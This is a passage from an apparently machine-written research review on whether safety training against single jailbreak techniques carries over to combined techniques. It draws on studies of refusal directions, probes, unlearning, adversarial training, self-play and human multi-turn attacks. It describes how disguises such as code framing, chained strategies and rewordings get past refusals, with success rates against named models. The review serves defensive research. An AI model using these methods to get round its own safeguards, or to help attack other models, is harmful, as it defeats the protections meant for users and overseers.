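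Refusal also has an advantage over the tasks in these experiments, because a model can refuse any request in much the same way, while a SCAN network has to produce a different sequence for each new command. In that respect, refusing is more like "turn left" than "jump", since the model has been trained to give the same response to many different inputs. Resistance to single techniques might therefore carry over to combinations better than single skills did.

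The advantage is smaller if the developer also wants to avoid over-refusal, because the model then has to recover the request that the techniques disguise and judge whether it is harmful. This requires most of the same decoding as answering the request.

### Do larger models close the gap?

Scaling improves a network's ability to handle new combinations when the training data allow it. If a developer trains refusal on varied, connected combinations of techniques, a larger model should therefore refuse more of the combinations missing from training. Larger models may also make combined attacks easier to detect. Redhardt and colleagues found that when a network handled new combinations well, a simple linear formula could usually identify the parts from its internal activity. If a language model understands a combined jailbreak, a filter might likewise be able to identify the techniques or the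 hidden request from the model's internal activity. Both predictions about jailbreaks are inferred from results on artificial tasks.

Larger models may widen the gap because models learn to understand text from an enormous variety of combinations, whereas safety training covers far fewer. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks gives models more practice at combining skills, and this can carry over to new subjects. After Yuan and colleagues trained a model to combine string functions, its accuracy on three-part problems in an unrelated number game rose to 35%, though it had practised only the game's basic steps. A developer could therefore make a model better at decoding combined jailbreaks by training it on harmless puzzles. It is unknown whether refusal would carry over in the same way.

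Older experiments by Qiu and colleagues, described in *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), point in the same direction. They tested how well models turn sentences into formal commands. Larger fine-tuned models generally handled new combinations no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. When models were given examples in the prompt instead, larger ones did better, though still not as well as smaller fine-tuned models. If refusal behaves like the fine-tuned skill and understanding like the skill learned from the prompt, scale would widen the gap between what models understand and what they refuse. But those models are several years old, and the comparison with refusal is only an analogy.

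Jailbreak measurements support parts of both cases. Wei and colleagues' combinations worked on GPT-4 but were apparently too complicated for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an example of better understanding helping the attacker. But two models withstood all the combinations that Timm and colleagues sampled, which shows that a highly capable system need not be easy to attack this way. Neither comparison isolates the effect of scale, because the models also differed in safety training and other safeguards.

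The experiments on composition suggest that the outcome depends more on safety training than on model size. A larger model patched only against single techniques would probably improve more at understanding new combinations than at refusing harmful requests that use them, while one trained to refuse under connected combinations could improve at both. To test this, a researcher could give models of several sizes the same patches and then apply the same new combinations to harmless and harmful requests. The answers to the harmless requests would show which combinations each model understands, and the answers to the harmful ones would show whether it refuses under those combinations.

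## Whether different jailbreaks exploit the same weakness inside the model

Many jailbreak techniques exploit the same weakness inside the model, but some attacks largely avoid it. Researchers found this by recording what happens inside models whose weights are public. If every technique worked by weakening the one signal that leads the model to refuse, protecting that signal would probably also protect against combinations. But when techniques act on different signals, a fix for one may not stop the others, and an attacker can combine those that still work.

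### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, where similar inputs tend to lie close together.

A direction in this space can correspond to a concept. To find one for harmfulness, researchers run the model on harmful and harmless requests, average the activations of each group and subtract:

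$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x)$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful requests, $B$ is the set of harmless ones, and $h(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer, usually at the end of the request. Researchers can steer the model by adding $r$ to the activations or subtracting it while the model runs, then see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity close to 0, so a similarity of 0.5 is substantial.

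A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something, such as whether a jailbreak will succeed. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but only an intervention such as steering can show that the information affects what the model does.

### The refusal feature

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) studied the direction $r$ defined above, which they call the refusal feature. Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that removing it makes models answer harmful requests and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones.

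Yu and colleagues applied four attacks to 400 harmful requests on three small models. Two search automatically for text that makes the model more likely to comply, one uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, and one uses templates written by people. For each attack, they measured how the successful prompts shifted the model's activations. All four shifts pointed partly against the refusal feature, making the activations for harmful requests more like those for harmless ones. When the researchers reset the feature to its usual level for harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working.

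That reset doesn't prove that the attacks work only through this feature. Adding the feature makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it could block an attack that worked mainly in some other way. Different attacks may also suppress the feature in different ways.

A refusal feature that different jailbreaks all suppress could still be useful to a developer. Yu and colleagues trained each model to refuse harmful requests while removing this feature from its activations, so the model had to learn to use other signs of harm. Removing the feature simulates an attack without jailbreak prompts. The table compares the average success rate of the four attacks after this training and after ordinary refusal training on the same data.

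| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Training with the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.6% | 16.5% | 7.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.9% | 41.6% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 34.8% | 26.5% | 9.2% |

Compliance with the harmless requests in XSTest fell by at most 4 percentage points.

This method may have an advantage against combinations, because techniques that act only on the refusal feature can do little more together than remove it, and the model has been trained to refuse without it. But when the researchers removed the feature from the trained models, they still gave harmful answers to 10% to 21% of harmful requests, down from 53% to 93% before training.

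Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the feature comes close to the worst possible disturbance of a model's activations. They compared it with 99 random directions for each request, which is a weak test in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some attacks still got past the training, often by getting the model to switch to another language or slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the feature from ordinary instructions, and they suggest using more varied text. A combination that includes a change of language might get past the training for the same reason.

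Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies sets of directions, spanning up to five dimensions, in which every direction affects refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions for 11 kinds of refusal and finds that their cosine similarities are typically 0.4 to 0.6, with a few pairs nearly perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, which is consistent with the directions sharing a common component and each having additional components of its own.

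### Using one jailbreak to stop another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared types of jailbreak by computing a "jailbreak vector" for each, the typical shift that type causes in the model's activations. They subtracted the activations for a plain harmful request from those for the same request with the jailbreak, then averaged the differences over many requests.

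The vectors resembled one another, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 on four models that were easy to jailbreak. Two control vectors, one for an unsuccessful jailbreak and one for happiness, were much less similar to the rest.

The researchers then took jailbreak prompts that had succeeded and subtracted a vector while the model processed them. They used vectors from the same type of jailbreak and from other types. The last two columns in the table show controls, in which they either removed the harmfulness direction from the vector before subtracting it or used a random vector of the same length.

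| Model | Attacks that still worked after subtracting a jailbreak vector | Same vector without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

A vector from one type of jailbreak stopped nearly all the other types. On the first three models, removing the harmfulness direction eliminated much of this effect, so these jailbreaks seem to succeed largely by making a request look less harmful to the model. On MPT 7B, removing that direction made almost no difference, so its jailbreaks must share something else.

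Ball and colleagues also found that the jailbreaks that reduced the harmfulness signal most did not succeed most often. On Qwen, one jailbreak reduced the signal only slightly but succeeded on about 96% of requests.

The steering lowered Qwen's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 16 percentage points, so some of the steering's apparent success on Qwen may come from damage to the model. The other three models in the table lost at most 2.8 points. A vector that pushes every input towards refusal could also block harmless requests, which MMLU doesn't measure.

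### Training against the harmful answer

Jailbreak prompts for the same request can look very different, but the resulting answers are usually similar. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, used this similarity to protect models against jailbreak techniques absent from their training. They paired each of 100 harmful requests, written without jailbreak prompts, with a refusal and a harmful answer. Some training methods taught the model only to give the refusal. Others, which they call unlearning, also made the harmful answer very unlikely or disrupted the activations that produce it.

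The models were tested on 100 harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, and the last column shows the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused. In the "forced opening" attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

| Training | Ten hand-made jailbreaks | Gradient search | Repeated rewriting | Forced opening | Harmless requests refused |
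|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.8% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 4.0% |
| Refusals only | 54.3% | 68% | 69% | 88% | 4.4% |
| Circuit Breaker | 3.9% | 3% | 7% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 4% | 15% | 0% | 29.6% |

Training the model to refuse plain requests gave little protection against jailbreaks, while both unlearning methods protected it against every attack in the table. Safe Unlearning, which makes harmful answers unlikely, also made the model refuse harmless requests much more often. Circuit Breaker, which pushes the activations for harmful answers away from their original directions, largely avoided this, but it often produced gibberish instead of a refusal.

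The undefended model had also received some fine-tuning on harmless conversations. Zhang and colleagues warn that this can weaken a model's safety, so attacks may succeed more often against it than against the released model.

Their explanation comes from comparing the model's activations for questions and answers. Plain harmful questions formed one cluster, but adding a jailbreak moved them into new clusters that refusal training had not covered. Harmful answers on many subjects formed their own cluster, so training the model against some of them also affected others nearby. In one answer on a subject outside the training, the probability of a key word fell from 51% to 0.004%. Many harmful answers also shared steps and opening phrases with those used in training.

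This is promising for combinations, because people who combine techniques usually want the same kind of answer as people who use only one. The defence could therefore work even if the combined prompt is unlike anything in the training data. It might work less well if a technique also changes the answer's language or format, since that could move the answer out of the cluster. Zhang and colleagues did not test this by comparing combinations with the individual techniques.

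The rewriting attack succeeded against Safe Unlearning more often than the other attacks did, usually on open-ended requests such as writing a persuasive article, which can have many different harmful answers. Protection was also weaker for subtle harms such as bias, and for requests whose harmfulness depends on context. The model with Safe Unlearning still gave useful answers to 97 of 100 harmless questions that drew on knowledge related to the training topics. Its high refusal rate on XSTest therefore seems to come from requests that look dangerous, not from a general loss of related knowledge.

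### Attacks that hide both harmfulness and refusal

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's request and a refusal direction slightly later, just before the answer. In the later layers of the models it studied, the two directions were nearly at right angles, so an attack could suppress one without suppressing the other.

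Three attacks affected the model's refusal and harmfulness directions differently. One suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction active, and another suppressed the harmfulness direction but left the refusal direction active. A third, which disguises the request as computer code, suppressed both, so the model's activations resembled those for a harmless request. The first attack fits what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, and the third fits what they call mismatched generalization.

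Chua and colleagues then trained models to activate both directions on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones. They applied the same training to the first part of the answer, because the first two attacks produced strong harmfulness signals again once the model began writing. The table compares their method, HARC, with two other defences that change activations during training, one of which is the circuit-breaking method that Zhang and colleagues tested.

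| Model and defence | Average success of three other attacks | Success of the code attack | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 45.7% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| With circuit breaking | 6.8% | 27.7% | 11.3% |
| With representation bending | 0.5% | 29.5% | 87.8% |
| With HARC | 2.7% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 70.4% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| With circuit breaking | 54.8% | 39.2% | 5.7% |
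| With representation bending | 1.7% | 2.5% | 100% |
| With HARC | 6.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

HARC stopped most of the other attacks without increasing over-refusal, but the code attack remained almost as successful as before. The only defence in the table that stopped it also refused every harmless request. Chua and colleagues explain that their training strengthens an existing signal, and the code attack leaves almost no signal. Adding a standard preference-training method cut the code attack's success on Llama to 6%, but on Qwen it still succeeded on 19% of requests, and the average across all four attacks rose from 13.3% to 26%.

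These results suggest that if training has linked both directions to refusal, a model can still refuse when a jailbreak suppresses only one of them. Combining a technique that suppresses one direction with a technique that suppresses the other could remove this protection. Chua and colleagues did not test such a combination, and they leave attacks designed to defeat HARC to future work.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, offer a more detailed explanation of why safety training might miss a disguised request. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each input combines tasks with the material to perform them on. The combination determines whether the input is safe, as with "design a bicycle" and "design a bomb".

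Safety fine-tuning changes a layer's weights from $W$ to $W+\Delta W$. For an input with activation $a$, the layer now computes

$$(W+\Delta W)a=Wa+\Delta W\,a$$

Jain and colleagues separated a layer's output into what the layer computed before safety training and what safety training added. The added part was large for unsafe inputs and almost zero for safe ones. It was also almost zero for successful jailbreaks, so the model processed them much as it had before safety training. This happened with jailbreaks modelled on competing objectives and on mismatched generalization. The strongest attacks had activations closest to those of safe inputs.

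So different jailbreaks can have a similar effect without sharing one feature that the developer could protect. Fine-tuning on technique A could add a correction that works for inputs containing A, but a second technique could move the activations outside the range where that correction works. This is an inference, since Jain and colleagues did not patch techniques one at a time.

Making the correction $\Delta W$ larger than it was after the simplest form of safety training did improve resistance to jailbreaks while preserving performance on safe inputs. The jailbreak results come from the artificial language, but Jain and colleagues confirmed on Llama models that safe and unsafe requests form separate clusters after safety training.

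### Whether probes recognize new techniques

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues were more pessimistic about a shared weakness in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025). They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each attempt would succeed. Some probes could detect only a single direction in the activations (a linear pattern), while others could detect more complicated patterns.

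The probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two when tested on new examples of methods seen in training. The researchers then repeated the training ten times, each time leaving out one of the ten most successful methods and testing the probe on it. Average accuracy in these tests was 41% to 64% on four of the models, depending on the model and the type of probe, and 74% to 79% on the fifth, Ministral 8B. Guessing would give 50%. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit distinct features, many of them nonlinear.

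The probes may also have done poorly because they learned how often each method succeeds, rather than why a prompt succeeds. If method A succeeds 90% of the time and method B 10%, a probe could be 90% accurate on both by recognizing the method and predicting its usual outcome. It would have no basis for judging an unfamiliar method, even if all the methods worked through the same feature. The mix of successes and failures in the held-out tests may also have differed from the balanced training data, which could push accuracy below 50%. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed a universal feature.

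Studies of other probes show that they can easily learn the wrong pattern. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a standard probe's median score fell from 0.99 to 0.87 when the clean examples closely matched the attacked conversations. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 from an attack that adapted to the defences. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that no method was best under every change in the data.

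Kirch's results are compatible with those of Yu and Ball because the groups asked different questions. Kirch and colleagues tried to predict which prompts would succeed, while the other two groups changed the model's activations and observed the response. Several techniques could weaken refusal through different internal processes, which would make it hard for a probe trained on one technique to predict whether another would succeed. Steering the activations near the end of those processes could still stop all of the techniques.

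The evidence for a shared weakness is strongest for attacks that leave the request in readable language, because Yu and colleagues used no attack based mainly on encoding, and Ball and colleagues left out two standard encodings that Wei and colleagues had tested. The code attack that Chua and colleagues found hardest to stop is similar to these encoding attacks.

The mechanism may also differ between models. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) uses nine ways of transforming requests to compare the likely openings of a model's answer before and after an attack. On Gemma 4, 75.6% of the most likely openings that were high-risk under attack had not been in the top 100 before it. On Qwen 3.8, the largest group (56.7%) had already been in the top 100 but became risky only in the context of the attack. The comparison covers the openings and not the activations that produced them, but it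 suggests a defence designed around one model's weakness may not suit another.

### Defences without known attacks

*Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a defence that doesn't need jailbreak examples. It starts with activations from harmful requests that the model refuses, then pushes them in various directions to simulate what a jailbreak might do. A second step trains a steering mechanism to return these altered activations to a state where the model refuses, while leaving activations from harmless requests unchanged. The two steps alternate, as in ordinary adversarial training.

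Attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three models and six classical families of jailbreak. The simulated activations don't have to match any one technique, so they could also include some that a combination of techniques would produce. Low success rates on separate families don't show whether the simulated activations include these.

### Evidence from combined attacks

Yu, Zhang, Kirch, Chua and Jain tested some hand-made jailbreaks that mix several techniques, but did not compare these combinations with the individual techniques in them, so the results don't isolate the effect of combining.

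Ball and colleagues came closer by testing a published attack that joins several techniques on three Llama models that had resisted most of their other jailbreaks. For each model, they took 20 successful examples of this attack and subtracted a jailbreak vector derived from a different, single technique. Their reported averages and standard deviations imply that this stopped all 20 attacks on both Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.2 3B, and 18 of 20 on Llama 3 8B. With random vectors, 57% to 85% of all the attacks they tested on these models still worked.

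This is direct evidence that a defence derived from one technique can stop a combination. But the sample is small and covers only one combination. Steering also differs from patching a model through training. It lowered the Llama models' MMLU accuracy by up to 5 points, and its effect on harmless requests is again unknown.

Prompt injection shows a similar pattern. *BASIS* (2026) trains probes on one of six attack types at a time and tests them on the others, including a combined type. On Qwen3-8B, every probe ranked all attacked inputs above all clean ones. This is encouraging for detection, but the perfect scores could partly reflect differences between the conversations, as in the study of prompt-injection probes above.

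By contrast, *LASH* (2026) reports that blending prompts that had each failed alone could produce activations resembling those of successful jailbreaks. The prompts' effects may have added up, as in the margin model, but the paper describes the blended activations as qualitatively different from those of the separate prompts.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities on any model with public weights. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the average shifts in activations that two techniques cause separately, and $d_{AB}$ the shift that they cause together. With $r$ as the refusal feature, the interaction between them is

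$$I=r^\top d_{AB}-\left(r^\top d_A+r^\top d_B\right)$$

If $I$ is zero, the effects on refusal add up. If it is negative, the combination suppresses refusal more than the sum of the separate effects, and if it is positive, less. Measuring $I$ and each shift before and after patching A and B would show whether the patches had weakened the techniques' effects or only given the model more margin.

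## Training on combinations instead of single techniques

A developer can train a model directly on combinations of techniques instead of patching each technique separately. Image classifiers trained on combined attacks resisted them much better than classifiers trained on the attacks separately, and networks trained on some combinations of skills could handle other combinations. To try this with a language model, a developer needs many combined jailbreaks and harmless prompts that look like them. *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao et al., 2024) introduced a large public collection of both.

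### How WildTeaming builds training data

WildTeaming collects techniques from real conversations and combines them at random. Jiang and colleagues followed six steps:

1. They took chatbot conversations that a moderation tool had flagged and kept the prompts that got harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model, about 16,850 in all.
2. They read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 techniques.
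3. GPT-4 found the plain request inside each prompt and labelled the techniques around it, adding new ones where needed. It counted about 105,000 uses.
4. They grouped techniques with similar definitions, which left 5,688 clusters.
5. For each harmful request, they drew two to seven techniques at random and had a language model rewrite the request using them.
6. Two classifiers discarded rewrites that had drifted off topic or become harmless.

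The users' own jailbreak prompts already combined more than six techniques on average, while prompts in three public safety-training datasets averaged about two.

The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses.

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Response to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and harmful | 50,050 | Refusal |
| Plain and harmless, but similar to a harmful request | 50,050 | Answer |
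| Combined techniques around a harmful request | 82,728 | Refusal |
| Combined techniques around a harmless request | 78,706 | Answer |

Training pairs each harmful prompt that combines techniques with the same refusal used for its plain version, so the model learns to respond to the disguised request as it would to the plain one.

### What each type of data adds

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary instructions, with refusals removed, plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The full mix had 50,000 examples of each type. The table below gives attack success rates on three tests: HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests; new combined prompts from WildTeaming; and DAN, a collection of jailbreak templates written by people. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless prompts that used combined techniques.

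| Safety data added | Plain requests | New combinations | DAN | Harmless combinations refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Combined, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| Combined, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on plain requests barely protected the model against combinations. The model trained on both kinds of combined prompt refused nearly all the new combinations but still answered a fifth of the plain harmful requests. A developer who trains on combinations therefore also needs to include simpler attacks.

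When trained without harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless combinations, presumably because it had learned to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. This problem would not have shown up on XSTest, where the model refused 7.2% of the plain, harmless prompts, slightly less than the 8.4% it refused when trained with no safety data.

Adding harmless combinations also reduced the success rate of DAN prompts from 44.3% to 16.0%. This may be because the model could no longer rely on a prompt's style and had to learn to recognize the request inside it. The extra training examples may also have helped.

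More safety data improved the results. Adding 2,000 examples made a large difference, but the model needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 ordinary instructions, to respond appropriately more than 95% of the time. The safety data had little effect on general ability. With all four types of data, the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 5.84 to 6.29, while its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%.

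### Combining techniques or adding variety

The test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, so they used the same techniques, but most of the combinations were probably new. There are about 16 million possible pairs of 5,688 techniques. If each number of techniques from two to seven was equally likely, the average prompt contained 9.3 pairs. The 50,000 harmful combinations in training could then cover at most 470,000 pairs, or 3%. The overlap with the test may be larger, because WildTeaming may draw some techniques more often and many clusters are similar.

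The 1.7% success rate on these prompts is therefore good evidence that training on some combinations protects against other combinations of the same techniques. DAN is a harder test because its prompts came from elsewhere, though the chat logs may include similar ones.

These results don't show whether the training prompts had to combine techniques. A prompt with several techniques also gives the model more examples of each one, and WildJailbreak includes far more techniques than most safety data. Training on the same variety of techniques one at a time might have worked as well, but no model in the paper's main comparison was trained that way.

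An experiment with four models could separate the effects of combining techniques and adding variety:

| | One technique per prompt | Several techniques per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 30 techniques | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| 3,000 techniques, including those 30 | Model 3 | Model 4 |

All four models would train on the same requests, with the same number of examples and matching harmless prompts. The researchers would then test them on combinations of the 30 shared techniques that never appeared together in the training data for models 2 and 4. If model 2 did much better than model 3, combining techniques would matter more than variety. If model 3 did as well as model 4, patching enough individual techniques would suffice. The researchers would also need to train second versions of models 1 and 3 on several times as many prompts, so that each technique appeared as often as it did for the models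 trained on combinations.

Differences in the amount of training data can easily distort such comparisons. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) removed one jailbreak type at a time from a detector's training data, then tested the detector on that type. Removing role play, the most common type, left the smallest training set, and the paper attributes part of the variation in its results to these differences in size.

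The training method may matter as much as the data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words. After training on plain harmful requests alone, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding hand-made jailbreaks and optimized text to the training raised this only to 96.6%, with almost no change in over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues also got broad protection by training models against harmful answers to plain requests. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues' model, which learned from examples of refusals and harmless answers, resisted few combinations until its training included them.

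### Training against an attacker that adapts

A fixed dataset contains only the attacks its creators thought of or found. Several groups have instead trained a defender against an attacker that keeps looking for new ones.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender responds to the rewritten version. A separate judge rewards the attacker when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, and rewards the defender for avoiding both.

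They prove that, in an idealized version of this game, the defender gives a safe response to every prompt once the game reaches equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy. If $D^*$ is the defender at equilibrium and $r$ is the judge's score, then

$$r\big(p,\,D^*(p)\big)\ge 0\quad\text{for every prompt } p$$

The proof assumes that a simple refusal always scores zero. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would use it, and the defender would do better by refusing, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The guarantee extends to combinations only if the attacker can find them and the judge scores them correctly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

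On WildJailbreak's combined prompts, self-play lowered the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-14B from 74.2% to 37.2%, while training on fixed attacks lowered it only to 50.5%. On DAN, the two methods had about the same attack success rate, at 10.6% and 10.4%.

An attacker can also settle on a few methods that work, which gives the defender little variety to learn from. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify attacks using WildTeaming's 35 original techniques. An attacker trained against a fixed model used the same technique in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no technique appeared in more than 30% of attacks, but the effective number of techniques was only 4.6.

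In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with separate attacker and defender models. Their best defender cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 85.9% to 21.2%, but on DAN only from 39.3% to 24.0%. They suggest it did worse on DAN because the attacker had narrowed to a few framings. Two methods for varying the attacker's wording did not restore a variety of strategies. They propose rewarding new strategies directly or adding outside jailbreaks to the training. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also uses one model for both roles, notes that the initial requests and the model's own creativity limit the variety of attacks.

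Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, gave their attacker a wider initial set of strategies, extracted from ten research papers. In the first round, it succeeded on 73% of requests against a defender already protected by circuit breaking. The researchers then trained the defender to refuse the successful attacks and let the attacker search again. Fiction and role play fell from about 25% of the successful strategies to under 5%, while technical and indirect wording became the most common. By the end of training, the attacker succeeded on 7% of requests.

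That 7% is the success rate of the attacker used in training, and a different attacker did much better. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its attacker, which can chain up to three strategies, succeeded more than 92% of the time against the defenders that Wang and colleagues released. Qi and colleagues say that the training attacker used one strategy per attempt, although some of its strategies were themselves mixtures. Chaining may explain only part of the new attacker's success, because it also had different strategies and could learn from failed attempts.

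Qi and colleagues used their attacker to train a filter, which they tested on nine sets of harmful prompts. The table compares the filter with versions trained on the same number of examples.

| Training attacks | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Fixed dataset from an attacker with 200 strategies | 89.6% |
| New attacks from a fixed set of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks from a fixed set of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
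| New attacks from a set that grows to 200 as the filter improves | 95.0% |

Doubling the fixed set of strategies raised the filter's accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. With 200 strategies, generating new attacks against the current filter added 2.9 points over using a fixed dataset, and letting the set of strategies evolve added another 2.5. Variety and adaptation therefore both seem to help, but most of the filter's accuracy came without either, since the starting filter already caught 84.7% of attacks.

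The filter was also tested on whole families of attacks left out of its training. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the attacker had 50 strategies and 26% when it had 200. With a set fixed at 50 strategies, they still succeeded 49% of the time. Some of what the filter learned therefore carried over to unfamiliar families, but even in the best of these results it missed about a quarter of the attacks. The tests did not isolate new combinations of familiar techniques.

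Harmless training examples were again essential. The finished filter allowed 80% of the harmless prompts in a difficult test. When Qi and colleagues left the harmless training prompts undisguised, the share fell to 59%, and when they removed those prompts from training, it fell to 25%.

### Human attackers over several turns

Most of these methods train on single prompts, but people can combine techniques over a conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red-teamers attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, and each person had 30 minutes per request. Human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the apparent successes.

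| Defence | Best automated attack | At least one of six automated attacks | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations during training, and DERTA teaches the model to refuse even partway through an answer. The human attackers succeeded on 70.4% of requests against the fourth defence, a closed model called Cygnet, although automated attacks had all failed in its developers' tests. They exceeded 70% success on three of the four defences, two of which had resisted almost all automated attacks.

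About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn, which suggests that conversation helped. But the automated attacks were limited to a single turn, so the experiment can't separate the effect of extra turns from that of human skill. Human skill might explain much of the gap between the human and automated attacks. Li and colleagues recommend caution in comparing the two and suggest testing people who have only one turn.

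The results are also weak evidence about patches for individual techniques. Li and colleagues left out defences trained against a particular attack, and red-teamers labelled each jailbreak with only its main technique, even if it combined several. A developer can still conclude that low success rates on automated, single-turn tests are not enough to predict how well a model will withstand a determined person.

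Self-play on single prompts made multi-turn attacks only modestly less successful. Liu and colleagues tested their models against an automated attacker that plans a conversation. The attacker's success rate fell from 88% to 62% on the 3B model, from 88% to 80% on the 7B model and from 76% to 66% on the 14B model.

Training on conversations may work better. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) used self-play to train models on attacks spread over several turns. The success rate of held-out multi-turn attacks fell from 17.0% to 7.7% for a Qwen model and from 63.0% to 48.5% for a Gemma model. Attack success against the Qwen model also fell by 68.3% on AdvBench and 52.6% on WildJailbreak, so the benefit extended beyond the requests used in training.

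### Ordinary rewordings

A model can also fail when nobody uses a jailbreak technique. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write about 1,000 natural questions related to each of 100 harmful requests, without asking for jailbreaks or adjusting the questions to fool the target model.

GPT-4o refused all 100 original requests. For 89 of them, at least one related question got an unsafe answer. Simple paraphrases got one for 67. Repetition alone doesn't explain this result. When each original request was sent 100 times, with some randomness in the answers, only three requests ever got an unsafe answer.

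With 1,000 questions per request, an attack can have a high success rate even if each question rarely works. If each question had an independent 0.22% chance of working, at least one of the 1,000 would work 89% of the time. In practice, an average of 3.6% of questions worked, or about 36 per request, but the successes were unevenly spread across requests. At least ten questions worked for 68 of the requests, and at least 100 worked for only eight.

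Some of the successful questions may also have been less harmful than the originals. The judge assessed the answer to the new question without checking whether it gave the attacker what the original request asked for. On GPT-3.5, the success rate fell as the questions became more similar to the originals. A loss of harmfulness in the less similar questions could explain this, but the model may also have recognized close rewordings more easily.

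Training on elaborate disguises may not fix a model that misses some harmful requests in ordinary language. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest this, since their model trained on combinations answered a fifth of plain harmful requests. Addepalli and colleagues propose adding the rewordings that get past a model to its safety training.

### Results on newer models

The models in the human and rewording studies date from 2024 or earlier. In 2026, Qi and colleagues tested newer models with an automated attacker that had up to 60 attempts per request. On HarmBench, it succeeded on 93.7% of requests against GPT-5.5, 93.0% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 78.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

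Older automated attacks would have made Claude Sonnet 4.6 look much more robust. One succeeded on just 1.5% of requests with the same number of attempts. A version of the new attacker that picked at random from 200 collected strategies succeeded on only 25.2%. An attacker that adapts its strategies can therefore find weaknesses that a long fixed list misses.

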